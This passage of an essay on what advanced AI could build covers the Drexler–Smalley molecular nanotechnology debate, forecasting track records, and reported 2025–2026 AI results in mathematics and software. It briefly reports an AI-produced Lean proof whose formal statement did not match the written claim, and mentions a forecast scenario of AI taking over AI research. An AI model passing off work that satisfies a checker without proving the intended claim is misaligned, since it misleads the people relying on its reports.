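Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. He argued that bringing the right molecules together at the right angle would do much of what an enzyme does, and that keeping other molecules away would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the conditions or make something else. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, just as pushing two people together does not make them fall in love. He thought the reactions that would work reliably made "a very, very short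 list". He also accused Drexler and his supporters of frightening children with stories about self-replicating robots.

Drexler had the better argument about fingers. *grey goo is unlikely*, a post sceptical of machines that outdo living cells, says that Smalley argued against an unworkable design he had made up himself. Smalley's claim about water also seems too strong, since chemists carry out many precise reactions without water, and some enzymes work in other liquids. In a 2004 letter reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had found no scientist willing to endorse Smalley's claim. But nobody knew how many reactions were reliable. Drexler could offer calculations and comparisons with known chemistry, but settling the question required experiments.

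Neither Drexler nor Smalley used Clarke's third law, but Drexler quoted a remark of Smalley's that resembles Clarke's first law. Smalley had said that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, and that those who call it impossible are probably wrong.

### What the official review concluded

In 2003 the US Congress asked for a study of whether manufacturers could build things by molecular self-assembly, in which molecules come together without anything placing them. The National Research Council's committee found that this already worked for materials and simple devices. The committee also decided to consider Drexler's more ambitious proposals.

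The committee explained why complex products need more than self-assembly. If each of *n* parts has a chance *e* of going in wrongly, and nothing corrects the mistakes, the chance of a perfect product is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With one error per million parts, a million-part product comes out right about 37% of the time, and a ten-million-part product about once in 22,000 attempts. Factories and living cells avoid this problem by checking and sorting parts along the way, and a molecular factory would have to do the same.

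The National Research Council said that Drexler's arguments for his factories used accepted science, but that nobody could reliably predict the error rates, speed and efficiency such systems would eventually reach, or even which reactions they could perform. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable if it existed, but not how to build it. The committee did not fully support either Drexler or Smalley, which was fair on the evidence then available. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the theory.

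### Ten months with a diamond

A few researchers tried to turn the theory into experiments. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led the Nanofactory Collaboration, which proposed a desktop factory that would make diamond-like products from simple raw materials such as natural gas. The physicist and blogger titotal, who wrote about the falling apple, reviewed the collaboration's record in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023). The collaboration had planned to be using many tools at once to assemble complex structures by 2023, and to have factories on sale by 2030.

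One of its papers simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At this scale, a tool cannot simply let go of what it holds. titotal compares the task to laying a brick by gluing it to your hand, gluing it to the wall and then tearing your hand away. In the simulation, the carbon pair was more stable on the tool than on the surface, so it tended to come away with the tool. A tool tipped with germanium failed four times out of five, and one tipped with silicon failed every time. In a later simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

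Philip Moriarty, an experimental physicist at the University of Nottingham, began work on diamond in 2008. The sharp tip of his microscope kept getting damaged, and after ten months he had only a few blurred images of the surface. He switched to silicon, where an experimenter can often repair the tip by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there, and move it back. The simulations had left out this problem, which stopped the experiment before anyone could test the tool.

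titotal considered research on diamond "fairly dead" and guessed that Drexler's factories were at least 60 years away at the current rate, if they were possible at all. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the current rate was beside the point. He wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years, and guessed that there was about a 50% chance of some very powerful kind of molecular factory, but only 5% that it would consist of diamond. titotal thought experiments would hold them up, because human laboratories work at human speed and automated ones take years to build. They agreed that some self-replicating machine more impressive than present life was very probably possible. Their disagreement was mostly about how many experiments it would take to find one, which neither had a good way to estimate.

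### Pairs of carbon atoms on silicon

In the 2023 review, titotal wrote that placing even one pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard. But in May 2026 a team at CBN Nano Technologies in Canada, including Merkle, reported placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on silicon.

The team first covers the silicon with hydrogen, which makes it unreactive, and then removes the hydrogen where it wants the carbon to go. It brings each bare spot up to a designed molecule that holds two carbon atoms, which bond to the silicon and stay there. The molecules sit on a surface of their own, so the microscope has a supply of identical tools and no longer depends on a single fragile tip. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a blog post by team member Damian Allis, describes an earlier set of tools that each carry one carbon atom with two hydrogens. The US Department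 of Energy had funded a project on a related method, for removing atoms, as early as 2018.

If the result holds up, it directly answers one of Smalley's objections, because the reaction takes place in a vacuum, without water or enzymes. But it adds only a little to his short list. The team worked mostly at 4 K (−269 °C), where, by the formula for Drexler's arm, the shaking is almost nine times smaller than at room temperature. *Teaching Atoms to Bond* notes that practical manufacturing would need tools that work faster, at room temperature and on other surfaces. Future Timeline (2026) reported in June that other scientists had not yet reviewed the paper. Allis said he had worked on the theory for over 22 years before seeing such an experiment.

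### What do living cells prove?

A common reply to people who doubt that molecular factories are possible is that every living cell contains one. A bacterial ribosome reads genetic instructions and joins up to about 20 amino acids a second in the right order, with perhaps one mistake in several thousand. A whole bacterium can copy itself in under an hour. Life therefore shows that programmable molecular machines are possible, and so are machines that copy themselves.

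But the proof covers only machines like those in cells, which are soft, work in water and rely on random motion to bring molecules together. Drexler's machines would be rigid, work in a vacuum and carry each part into place. Similarly, birds show that heavier-than-air flight is possible, but supersonic flight needed different evidence, which engineers eventually got.

The absence of diamond machines in nature isn't strong evidence against them either. Evolution didn't produce the jet engine, because it can only reach a design through a series of organisms that each survive. Biology does suggest some practical problems, though. *grey goo is unlikely* points out that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, and a self-copying machine that needed a rare material would be limited in the same way.

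The existence proof applies to the proteins at the start of the 2008 scenario, but it may not apply to the machines at the end. titotal doubts that protein machines would help much with the transition from one to the other. A soft protein arm would hold a tool less steadily than the instruments physicists already have, and it would not stop two tools from sticking together.

### How far should the case change anyone's mind?

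Suppose a forecast depends on five steps, and each has an 80% chance of working if the earlier ones do. The forecast then has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of coming true. If the first step succeeds, the chance rises only to 0.8⁴, or 41%. But someone who had given the first step a 10% chance, and agreed about the rest, would have started at 4% and should now also be at 41%. AlphaFold 2 should therefore greatly raise the estimates of critics whose main objection was that protein folding was intractable, and barely change those of critics who, like Smalley, doubted the chemistry of the later steps.

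Proponents can fairly say that a program far short of superintelligence solved a problem many people thought hopeless, and that an eminent chemist was too quick to call Drexler's machines impossible. The rest of the scenario has not followed in the years since 2020. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because his one-week timeline starts when a very fast, general mind can design proteins for any job. But predicting protein shapes has turned out to be a smaller part of the task than the phrase "solving protein folding" may have suggested.

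Critics can point to a poor record on dates. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and titotal reports that Drexler's rough estimate in 1995 was 2015. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, expected that it would be helping to overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s. Critics can also point out that AlphaFold 2 needed decades of laboratory work, and that a damaged microscope tip held up the diamond research more than any lack of ideas did. But these delays happened to human researchers, so they are weak evidence about how long an AI would take, and they don't show that the machines are impossible.

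The debate made progress because Drexler specified a mechanism and the physics it relied on. Smalley could then object to particular reactions, the National Research Council could list what nobody had demonstrated, and experimenters could try parts of the proposal. If Drexler had said only that advanced technology always looks like magic, nobody could have tested his claim. Anyone following the forecast now can look for specific results, such as carbon structures several layers high, a measured error rate at room temperature and, much later, a molecular tool that makes another working tool.

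## How good are people at saying what will prove possible?

Smalley may have been wrong to call Drexler's machines impossible. Yudkowsky guessed that they would arrive by 2010, and they did not. Clarke was much more interested in mistaken claims of impossibility than in premature predictions. In *Profiles of the Future*, he collected scientists' confident statements that something could not be done, and sorted them into failures of nerve and failures of imagination.

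### Failures of nerve

A failure of nerve occurs when someone has all the facts needed to see that a thing is possible but still denies it. Clarke's chapter on these mistakes appears, slightly shortened, in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017). Most of his examples are about aeroplanes and rockets, and several include calculations that a reader can check.

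A few years after the first aeroplanes flew, the astronomer William Pickering argued that they would never be fast. He pointed out that the power needed to push something through the air rises as the cube of its speed. If 30 horsepower gave 40 miles an hour, then 100 miles an hour would require

30 × (100/40)³ ≈ 470 horsepower,

which seemed hopeless. The rule is sound, but only if the aeroplane's shape and the density of the air stay the same. A Spitfire of 1938, the year Pickering died, reached about 360 miles an hour with an engine of roughly 1,000 horsepower. By Pickering's calculation it would have needed about 22,000. Better streamlining and thinner air at high altitude made up the difference.

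In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton used a similar argument against sending anything to the Moon. A gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories of energy to escape the Earth, and a gram of nitroglycerine supplies less than 1,500, so he concluded that it couldn't lift even itself. But the fuel doesn't have to escape, because a rocket burns it and leaves it behind. According to Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation, a rocket that turned all the energy of nitroglycerine into exhaust speed would have to weigh about 24 times as much at launch as at the end. That is difficult but not impossible, and kerosene burned with liquid oxygen releases more energy per gram than nitroglycerine.

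The Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell made the largest error. In 1941 he calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at launch for every pound it took to the Moon and back. Clarke put the true figure at about one ton. Campbell's mathematics was correct, but he had assumed an inefficient route and such low acceleration that the rocket would waste most of its fuel fighting gravity.

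Each of these critics analysed a machine that no competent engineer would have built. Smalley did much the same when he assumed that Drexler's machines would have fingers. Anyone told that a calculation rules something out should therefore ask which design it assumes.

Clarke's list also includes Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research during the Second World War. In December 1945 Bush told a Senate committee that a rocket able to carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles was "impossible for many years". The Soviet Union tested one less than twelve years later. Bush was too pessimistic, but his claim was about timing, and his reasons were not foolish. The bomb weighed five tons, so the rocket would have to weigh about 200 tons, and the largest in existence weighed 14. The United States largely gave up on long-range rockets until bombs got lighter, while the Soviet Union built the 200-ton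 rocket. Both countries had access to the same physics but differed in how much they were willing to spend.

### Failures of imagination

A failure of imagination is more forgivable, because the person reasons correctly from the known facts but a vital fact is still undiscovered. Clarke's main example is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn what the stars are made of. Nobody could collect a sample, and Comte saw no other way to find out. In 1859, two years after his death, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each chemical element leaves its own pattern of lines in a spectrum of light, so astronomers could work out what a star is made of from its light.

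Before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, nobody had predicted that doctors would be able to see inside a living body without cutting it open. Clarke recommends that forecasters first imagine going back to 1900 and ask how much of today's technology the best scientists then could have understood.

This exercise helps correct overconfidence, but it doesn't help forecasters identify which impossible-looking things will turn out to be possible. Clarke says that breakthroughs "can never be anticipated". The astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued against aeroplanes at about the time the Wright brothers were building one, thought a breakthrough might make flight practical, but the one he had in mind was a way to neutralise gravity. The Wright brothers flew without such a method, and nobody has discovered one since.

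### Which mistakes people remember

Clarke complains about the "remarkably selective memories of the pessimists", who switch from "it's impossible" to "I said it could be done all the time". His own collection is selective too, since he looked for denials that had failed. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines. It has been right for 250 years, but few people tell that story because it is dull. Clarke wouldn't have disagreed with the Academy, since he used perpetual motion as his example of a truly wild dream when he mocked the experts who dismissed the light bulb.

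Suppose scientists have confidently declared 1,000 things impossible and were right about 95% of them. The 50 mistakes would be enough to fill an entertaining book, and its readers might conclude that such statements are nearly always wrong. Every example in the book would be genuine, but readers couldn't work out the failure rate without knowing about the 950 correct statements it left out.

Failed predictions are also easy to forget. In 1949 Clarke predicted that there would be robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. By then Mars had two defunct American Viking landers and the remains of a few Soviet probes. In 1960 he imagined that fusion-powered factories might be extracting metals from the sea by the end of the century. People seldom quote either prediction. Measuring how good forecasters are requires collecting their predictions before checking which came true.

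### Scoring Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research tried to do this for Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of science fiction. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked for the study because critics of his AI forecasts often said that nobody can predict the distant future. He chose these writers because they were famous for their stories rather than for being right. That reduces the selection problem but may not remove it, since a writer whose imagined future soon looked silly might never have become one of the Big Three.

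Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes how Arb gathered 475 files of the three men's essays, books and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction. Arb searched these for predictions about technology and graded each as correct, incorrect, or in a third category for ambiguous predictions and near misses. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no existing trend pointed to it). The scores below are for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

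| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate leaving out the third group | Hit rate counting it as wrong | Difficult predictions (4 or 5), correct against incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 to 11 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 to 10 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 to 16 |

Asimov's best predictions were impressive. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a crewed expedition. He also expected telephones with screens on which people could study documents and read books. However, he thought cars would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. He gave a definite date for six difficult predictions about technology and got five right, but six is a very small sample. Someone with a 50% chance of being right on each would get at least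 five of six right about one time in nine.

Heinlein did much worse, and some of his correct predictions were easy, such as that nobody would invent time travel. Karnofsky calls Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's unserious. He concludes that the three did about as well as one might expect of thoughtful people who put little effort into forecasting, and that forecasts about AI deserve to be taken seriously even if they are no better.

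### Why graders disagree

Much of the disagreement about such records comes from the grading rules. Karnofsky left out the near misses, which helps all three writers, as the table shows. A stricter grader would also exclude statements that hardly count as predictions. Arb marked as correct a remark that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest", which could hardly have turned out false. It also gave credit for predicting that pollution would become a more obvious problem, which was already happening.

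Even a definite prediction can be hard to interpret. Heinlein wrote in 1950 that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door and would be "yours when you pay for it". Arb took this to mean cheap commercial travel and marked it wrong. A reader objected that Heinlein meant the technology would be ready if somebody was willing to pay, which would make the prediction much closer to the truth.

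Graders also disagree about Clarke's 1964 prediction about telephones. He said people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their location, and could do business from Bali as easily as from London. Karnofsky lists this as a success. On The Technium, Kelly calls the forecast "only half right", because Clarke also said people would communicate instead of commuting, and most still commute.

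Scores for Kurzweil's predictions vary widely. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, credited him with 127 correct or nearly correct predictions out of 147, or 86%. But on a strict reading of the list Diamandis cited, only 4 of the 59 gradable predictions came true, or about 7%. Volunteers also rated 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. They gave almost three times as many ratings of false or weakly false as of true or weakly true, and only 3 predictions had an average rating that rounded to "true". His predictions for 2009 had done better, with about as many on the true side as on the false side.

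Confidence matters as well as the hit rate. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a famous set of professional forecasts, about 45% of which graders later judged accurate. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, thinks Kahn and Wiener were 90 to 95% confident. One way to measure such a mismatch is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If they had put every prediction at 90%, their score would have been

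0.45 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.55 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.45.

Lower scores are better, and assigning 50% to every prediction would have scored 0.25. Karnofsky argues that forecasts can contain useful information even when the forecaster is far too confident. That is fair, but readers need to know how much to discount such forecasts.

Knowing a subject well seems to help. In the mid-1990s, memos by Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives described in detail how the web browser could come to matter more than the operating system, which is largely what happened. But knowledge doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction. In 2007 Gates's successor as chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

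All these scores measure the writers' sense of timing more than their sense of what is possible. Most of the Big Three's predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave each of those the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. If an invention arrives later than that, the prediction counts as a mistake, even though the writer was right that somebody could build it.

### What Brooks got right and wrong

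In his 2017 essay for MIT Technology Review, Brooks described a program that could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park". A person who gave that label could also say roughly how far people can throw a Frisbee, or whether a three-month-old baby can play. Brooks, too, used the words "no chance", writing that computers able to label such images had no chance of answering these questions.

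Brooks was right about the programs of 2017, which produced labels and could not take questions. But in 2023 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT's users upload a photograph and ask about it, and questions like his soon became easy. People who took his example as a sign of what AI would be unable to do for decades were proved wrong within six years. This fits Clarke's description of a failure of imagination, except that the key invention, the transformer neural network, had been published a few months before Brooks's essay.

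Brooks has done better with dates. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. For many he gave the earliest year the event could happen. He said no major American city would have a driverless taxi service before 2021, even one limited to fixed pick-up points, and that such services would not reach ten major cities before 2025. General Motors, by contrast, planned to launch driverless taxis in big cities in 2019, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million of them on the road the next year. At the end of 2024, Waymo, the leading company, offered rides to the public in only three big cities.

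In another case Brooks seems to have been too cautious. He didn't expect a driverless service to take passengers between any two points in even part of a major city before 2032, but by 2024 Waymo was offering something very close to that in San Francisco. He also gave himself credit for predicting that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would appear between 2023 and 2027, citing the arrival of large language models. A strict grader could object that these models are a form of deep learning.

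It is easier to predict correctly that something won't happen before 2025 than to predict what will happen in 2025. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all of his first 23 settled bets, mostly against people who expected something dramatic. Such bets are a good way to expose exaggerated claims, but someone who always bets against dramatic change will be right in most years and wrong in the year it happens.

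### Recent forecasts about AI

Since 2022, forecasters have often underestimated how well AI would score on tests. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. One question was when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The median expert answered 2030 and the median superforecaster 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

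The institute has since found a similar gap on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming contest problems. When the test appeared in 2025, leading models solved none of its hardest problems on the first attempt. The institute's median expert predicted that the best score on these problems in 2026 would be 14%, but a model has scored 33% on one set of them. One set is limited evidence, but the institute thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

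Some prominent forecasts were too fast instead. In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who had argued with titotal about molecular factories, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group, now called the AI Futures Project, later estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, and afterwards revised this figure upwards. At 65%, developments that the scenario places in April 2027 would arrive around May 2028. This 13-month delay is small compared with the gap between the scenario and its critics, many of whom expected no such developments for decades. But the estimate covers only one year, and the most dramatic events in the scenario come later.

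These results are consistent with Brooks's record with taxis. Researchers can run a programming test in an afternoon, but a taxi company needs vehicles, permits and evidence that its cars are safe in rain and roadworks. Someone could underestimate how well the next model will do on a test and still be right to expect driverless taxis to spread slowly.

### Does Clarke's first law work as a rule?

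The first half of Clarke's law is that a distinguished elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right. This is nearly impossible to refute if the scientist gives no date, because a defender can always say that the thing will come later. When graders supplied dates for Clarke's own predictions about what technology would be able to do, 85 were right and 82 were wrong. "Almost certainly" is therefore far too strong for predictions about what will exist by a particular year.

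Whether the second half is true, that a scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, depends on why the scientist says so. If the reason is a law that physicists have tested in every way they can, the scientist is very probably right, as with perpetual motion. If the reason is just that nobody knows a method, as with Comte and the stars, a discovery can prove the scientist wrong at any time, so "never" is too strong. A calculation like Bickerton's can rule out only the design it assumes. And a scientist who says "not for many years" may be wrong by a decade, as Bush was, or right, as Brooks has mostly been about taxis.

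Clarke's law is therefore a poor guide to whether AI could build a particular thing. A critic who says that AI will never end ageing, because no known treatment could do it, is making Comte's mistake. But a critic who doubts that AI will end ageing by 2035, because the trials would take longer, is making a claim about time, and Clarke's stories about aeroplanes and rockets are weak evidence against it.

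## What have AI systems built and discovered so far?

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved several mathematical statements that people had been trying to prove for decades, including one that dates from 1859. They have achieved much less in medicine and materials. This may be partly because the fourth premise, that nothing else the work requires is missing, is easier to satisfy in mathematics. A proof needs no metal, cells or patients, and a computer can check it.

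### From test questions to open problems

When the research organisation Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set. The two tests differ slightly, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut this tier from 50 problems to 43. But the faulty problems can't explain most of the rise, because a model that failed only on those would have scored far more than 5%.

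The people who wrote those problems already knew the answers. Open problems are a harder test. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that GPT-5 had only found published papers containing the solutions. Bloom listed a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution. Less than three months later, AI systems solved an Erdős problem for which nobody could find an earlier solution.

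In August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, then the best-known open problem in mathematics. Howlett explained in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had not proved the hypothesis itself. A proof of the hypothesis came 100 days later.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had worked out with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. It was written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

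The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked the proof by computer in a day. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, which experts had vetted. Several separately written proof checkers then accepted the proof.

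Alpöge and Claude both contributed to the work. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's argument needs a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he devised a series of transformations to replace it, and that Claude calculated how many the proof needed. He writes that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and that his account of Claude's part "might make zero sense".

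James Maynard, who won a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, was excited by the result but found it slightly unsatisfying because no human yet fully understands the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to pay its million-dollar prize for a solution, because it wrote the rules before anyone expected AI to be involved.

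This resembles the case of the eleventh-century householder and the air conditioner. People could find out that the proof was correct, even though they could not have told by reading it.

### What does a computer check establish?

Lean can check that an argument proves the statement in a file, but not that the statement is the one people care about. Suppose someone claims to have proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but the file says only "the sum of two whole numbers". Lean would accept the proof, but it wouldn't prove the conjecture.

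On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the equations describing fluid flow can break down in a finite time, a question that had been open for about 90 years. According to company figures reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), the effort took 10,000 agents 88 hours, equivalent to about a century of continuous running for a single agent.

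A month later a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a genuine solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. The result also covers only a fluid that an outside force is pushing. The official wording of the prize problem allows such a force, but mathematicians also want to know whether a fluid can break down when left alone. Another team claimed a further Navier–Stokes result in November. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported at the time that nobody outside that team had checked it.

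The mismatch was more serious for Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The theory's predictions are extremely accurate, but nobody had proved that its mathematics is sound. OpenAI announced in October that a model had done so, and asked five physicists to examine the proof before anyone else saw it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the physicists write that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it described was Yang–Mills theory. They had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it relied on.

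Tadeusz Balaban did most of that work, developing the techniques in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says he believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". If he is right, a lack of skilled labour was the main reason the result took three decades longer, and AI ought to remove that kind of delay. The other half of the prize problem, showing that the theory predicts no massless particles, is still open. Witten sees no similar earlier work for an AI to build on there, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

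### How many did it fail to solve?

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model produced results on about 9% of them. This estimate is rough, because a group may cover several problems and some results are partial progress.

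The success rate was only 9%, but specialists had failed to solve these problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive service for individuals. With so little computing needed, a model can be useful even if it fails ten times for every success, provided that somebody can tell the successes from the failures. Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, but many do not.

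OpenAI says a single agent produced nearly all of the results from a single prompt, but it did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the work. His doubt is about how OpenAI got the results. How much help the model had doesn't affect whether a proof is correct, but it matters to anyone using the results to predict what AI will do next.

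### Limits that moved in both directions

Some of the new results concern what computers can and cannot do, so they bear directly on the limits that any superintelligence would face.

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both released proofs that the exponential time hypothesis is false, and a month later Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of finding yes-or-no choices that satisfy every condition in a long list, where each condition involves three choices, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or don't invite Carol". Trying all the combinations of *n* choices takes 2ⁿ steps. Cleverer methods take fewer, but the hypothesis states that every method needs at least 2^(δ*n*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed number δ greater than zero. Most computer scientists believed it, and hundreds of papers rely on it.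 OpenAI asked the scientists who had proposed the hypothesis to help examine its proof (Engadget, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*).

The practical effect may be small. Suppose, for illustration, that a new method took 2^√*n* steps for *n* choices. With 10,000 choices, that would be 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of, say, 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A computer doing 10¹⁵ steps a second would still need 40 million years. The refutations also don't provide a fast method for the travelling salesman problem and its relatives. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* points out that P versus NP, the question of whether such a method exists, remains open.

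Computers constantly multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps. Since 1969, researchers had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it to fall eventually to 2. OpenAI claims to have proved that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, which would mean they were too optimistic. For *n* = 1,000, *n*³ is a billion and *n*^(9/4) is about 5.6 million, but these figures ignore constant factors that can make a method with a lower exponent useless in practice.

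*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) notes that the machine check of this result is partial. The Russian report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers only methods without division, while the written proof allows division. When the proof appeared, no independent expert had announced a review of it.

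A third result concerns two similar quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 13 × 13 grid, each is a sum of more than six billion products. A shortcut gives the determinant in under a thousand multiplications and divisions, but nobody has found anything like it for the permanent. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no such shortcut exists, and on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of his conjecture. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that, by Anthropic's proof, the number of steps needed for an *n* × *n* grid must grow at least as fast as exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) for some constant *c*. This is faster than any fixed power of *n* but far slower than the roughly 2ⁿ steps of the best known method.

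Three separate proof checkers have accepted Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). But NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's documentation: "No human mathematician has checked the proof."

If these results hold up, most experts were wrong about 3-SAT and many were wrong about matrices. So a limit that experts only believe in is weaker evidence about what AI could do than a proved one. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected a result like the matrix one to be much easier than settling P versus NP. He now feels that a proof that P and NP differ is "not far". Such a proof would mean that no mind, however intelligent, could find a fast general method for the travelling salesman problem.

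### Software that came with its own tests

AI agents ported Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. One engineer supervised the port, which involved 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days. That averages one line every 1.8 seconds, day and night, so the engineer can't have read it all carefully.

Bun's programmers had already written a large collection of tests for checking whether a new version behaves like the old one. It is still uncertain how the new version behaves in situations the tests don't cover, and how easily people will be able to maintain half a million lines of code that none of them wrote.

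Sixteen copies of Claude had a similar advantage when they wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a machine. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described the project in February 2026. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long, cost just under $20,000, and could compile Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers. But the programs it produced ran more slowly than those from GCC, an established compiler, even with GCC's speed improvements switched off. Carlini also used GCC to check the new compiler's work.

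In both projects, people had already built something that did the same job. The results are good evidence that AI can do a great deal of skilled programming quickly. They are weaker evidence that it can decide what is worth building. Difficulty with that decision may be part of the reason AI has increased coding activity so much more than finished releases.

### Can AI do AI research?

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested this more directly. It gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished AI papers, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the two papers then judged the agents' results and rejected both. Repeating one of the tests with an OpenAI model produced a similar outcome.

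These are only two cases, and researchers who have spent months on a question may be hard on anyone who answers it differently. However, the agents were weak in a part of the work that no program could check for them. A program can check that an experiment ran without errors, but it can't easily check that the experiment answers the question.

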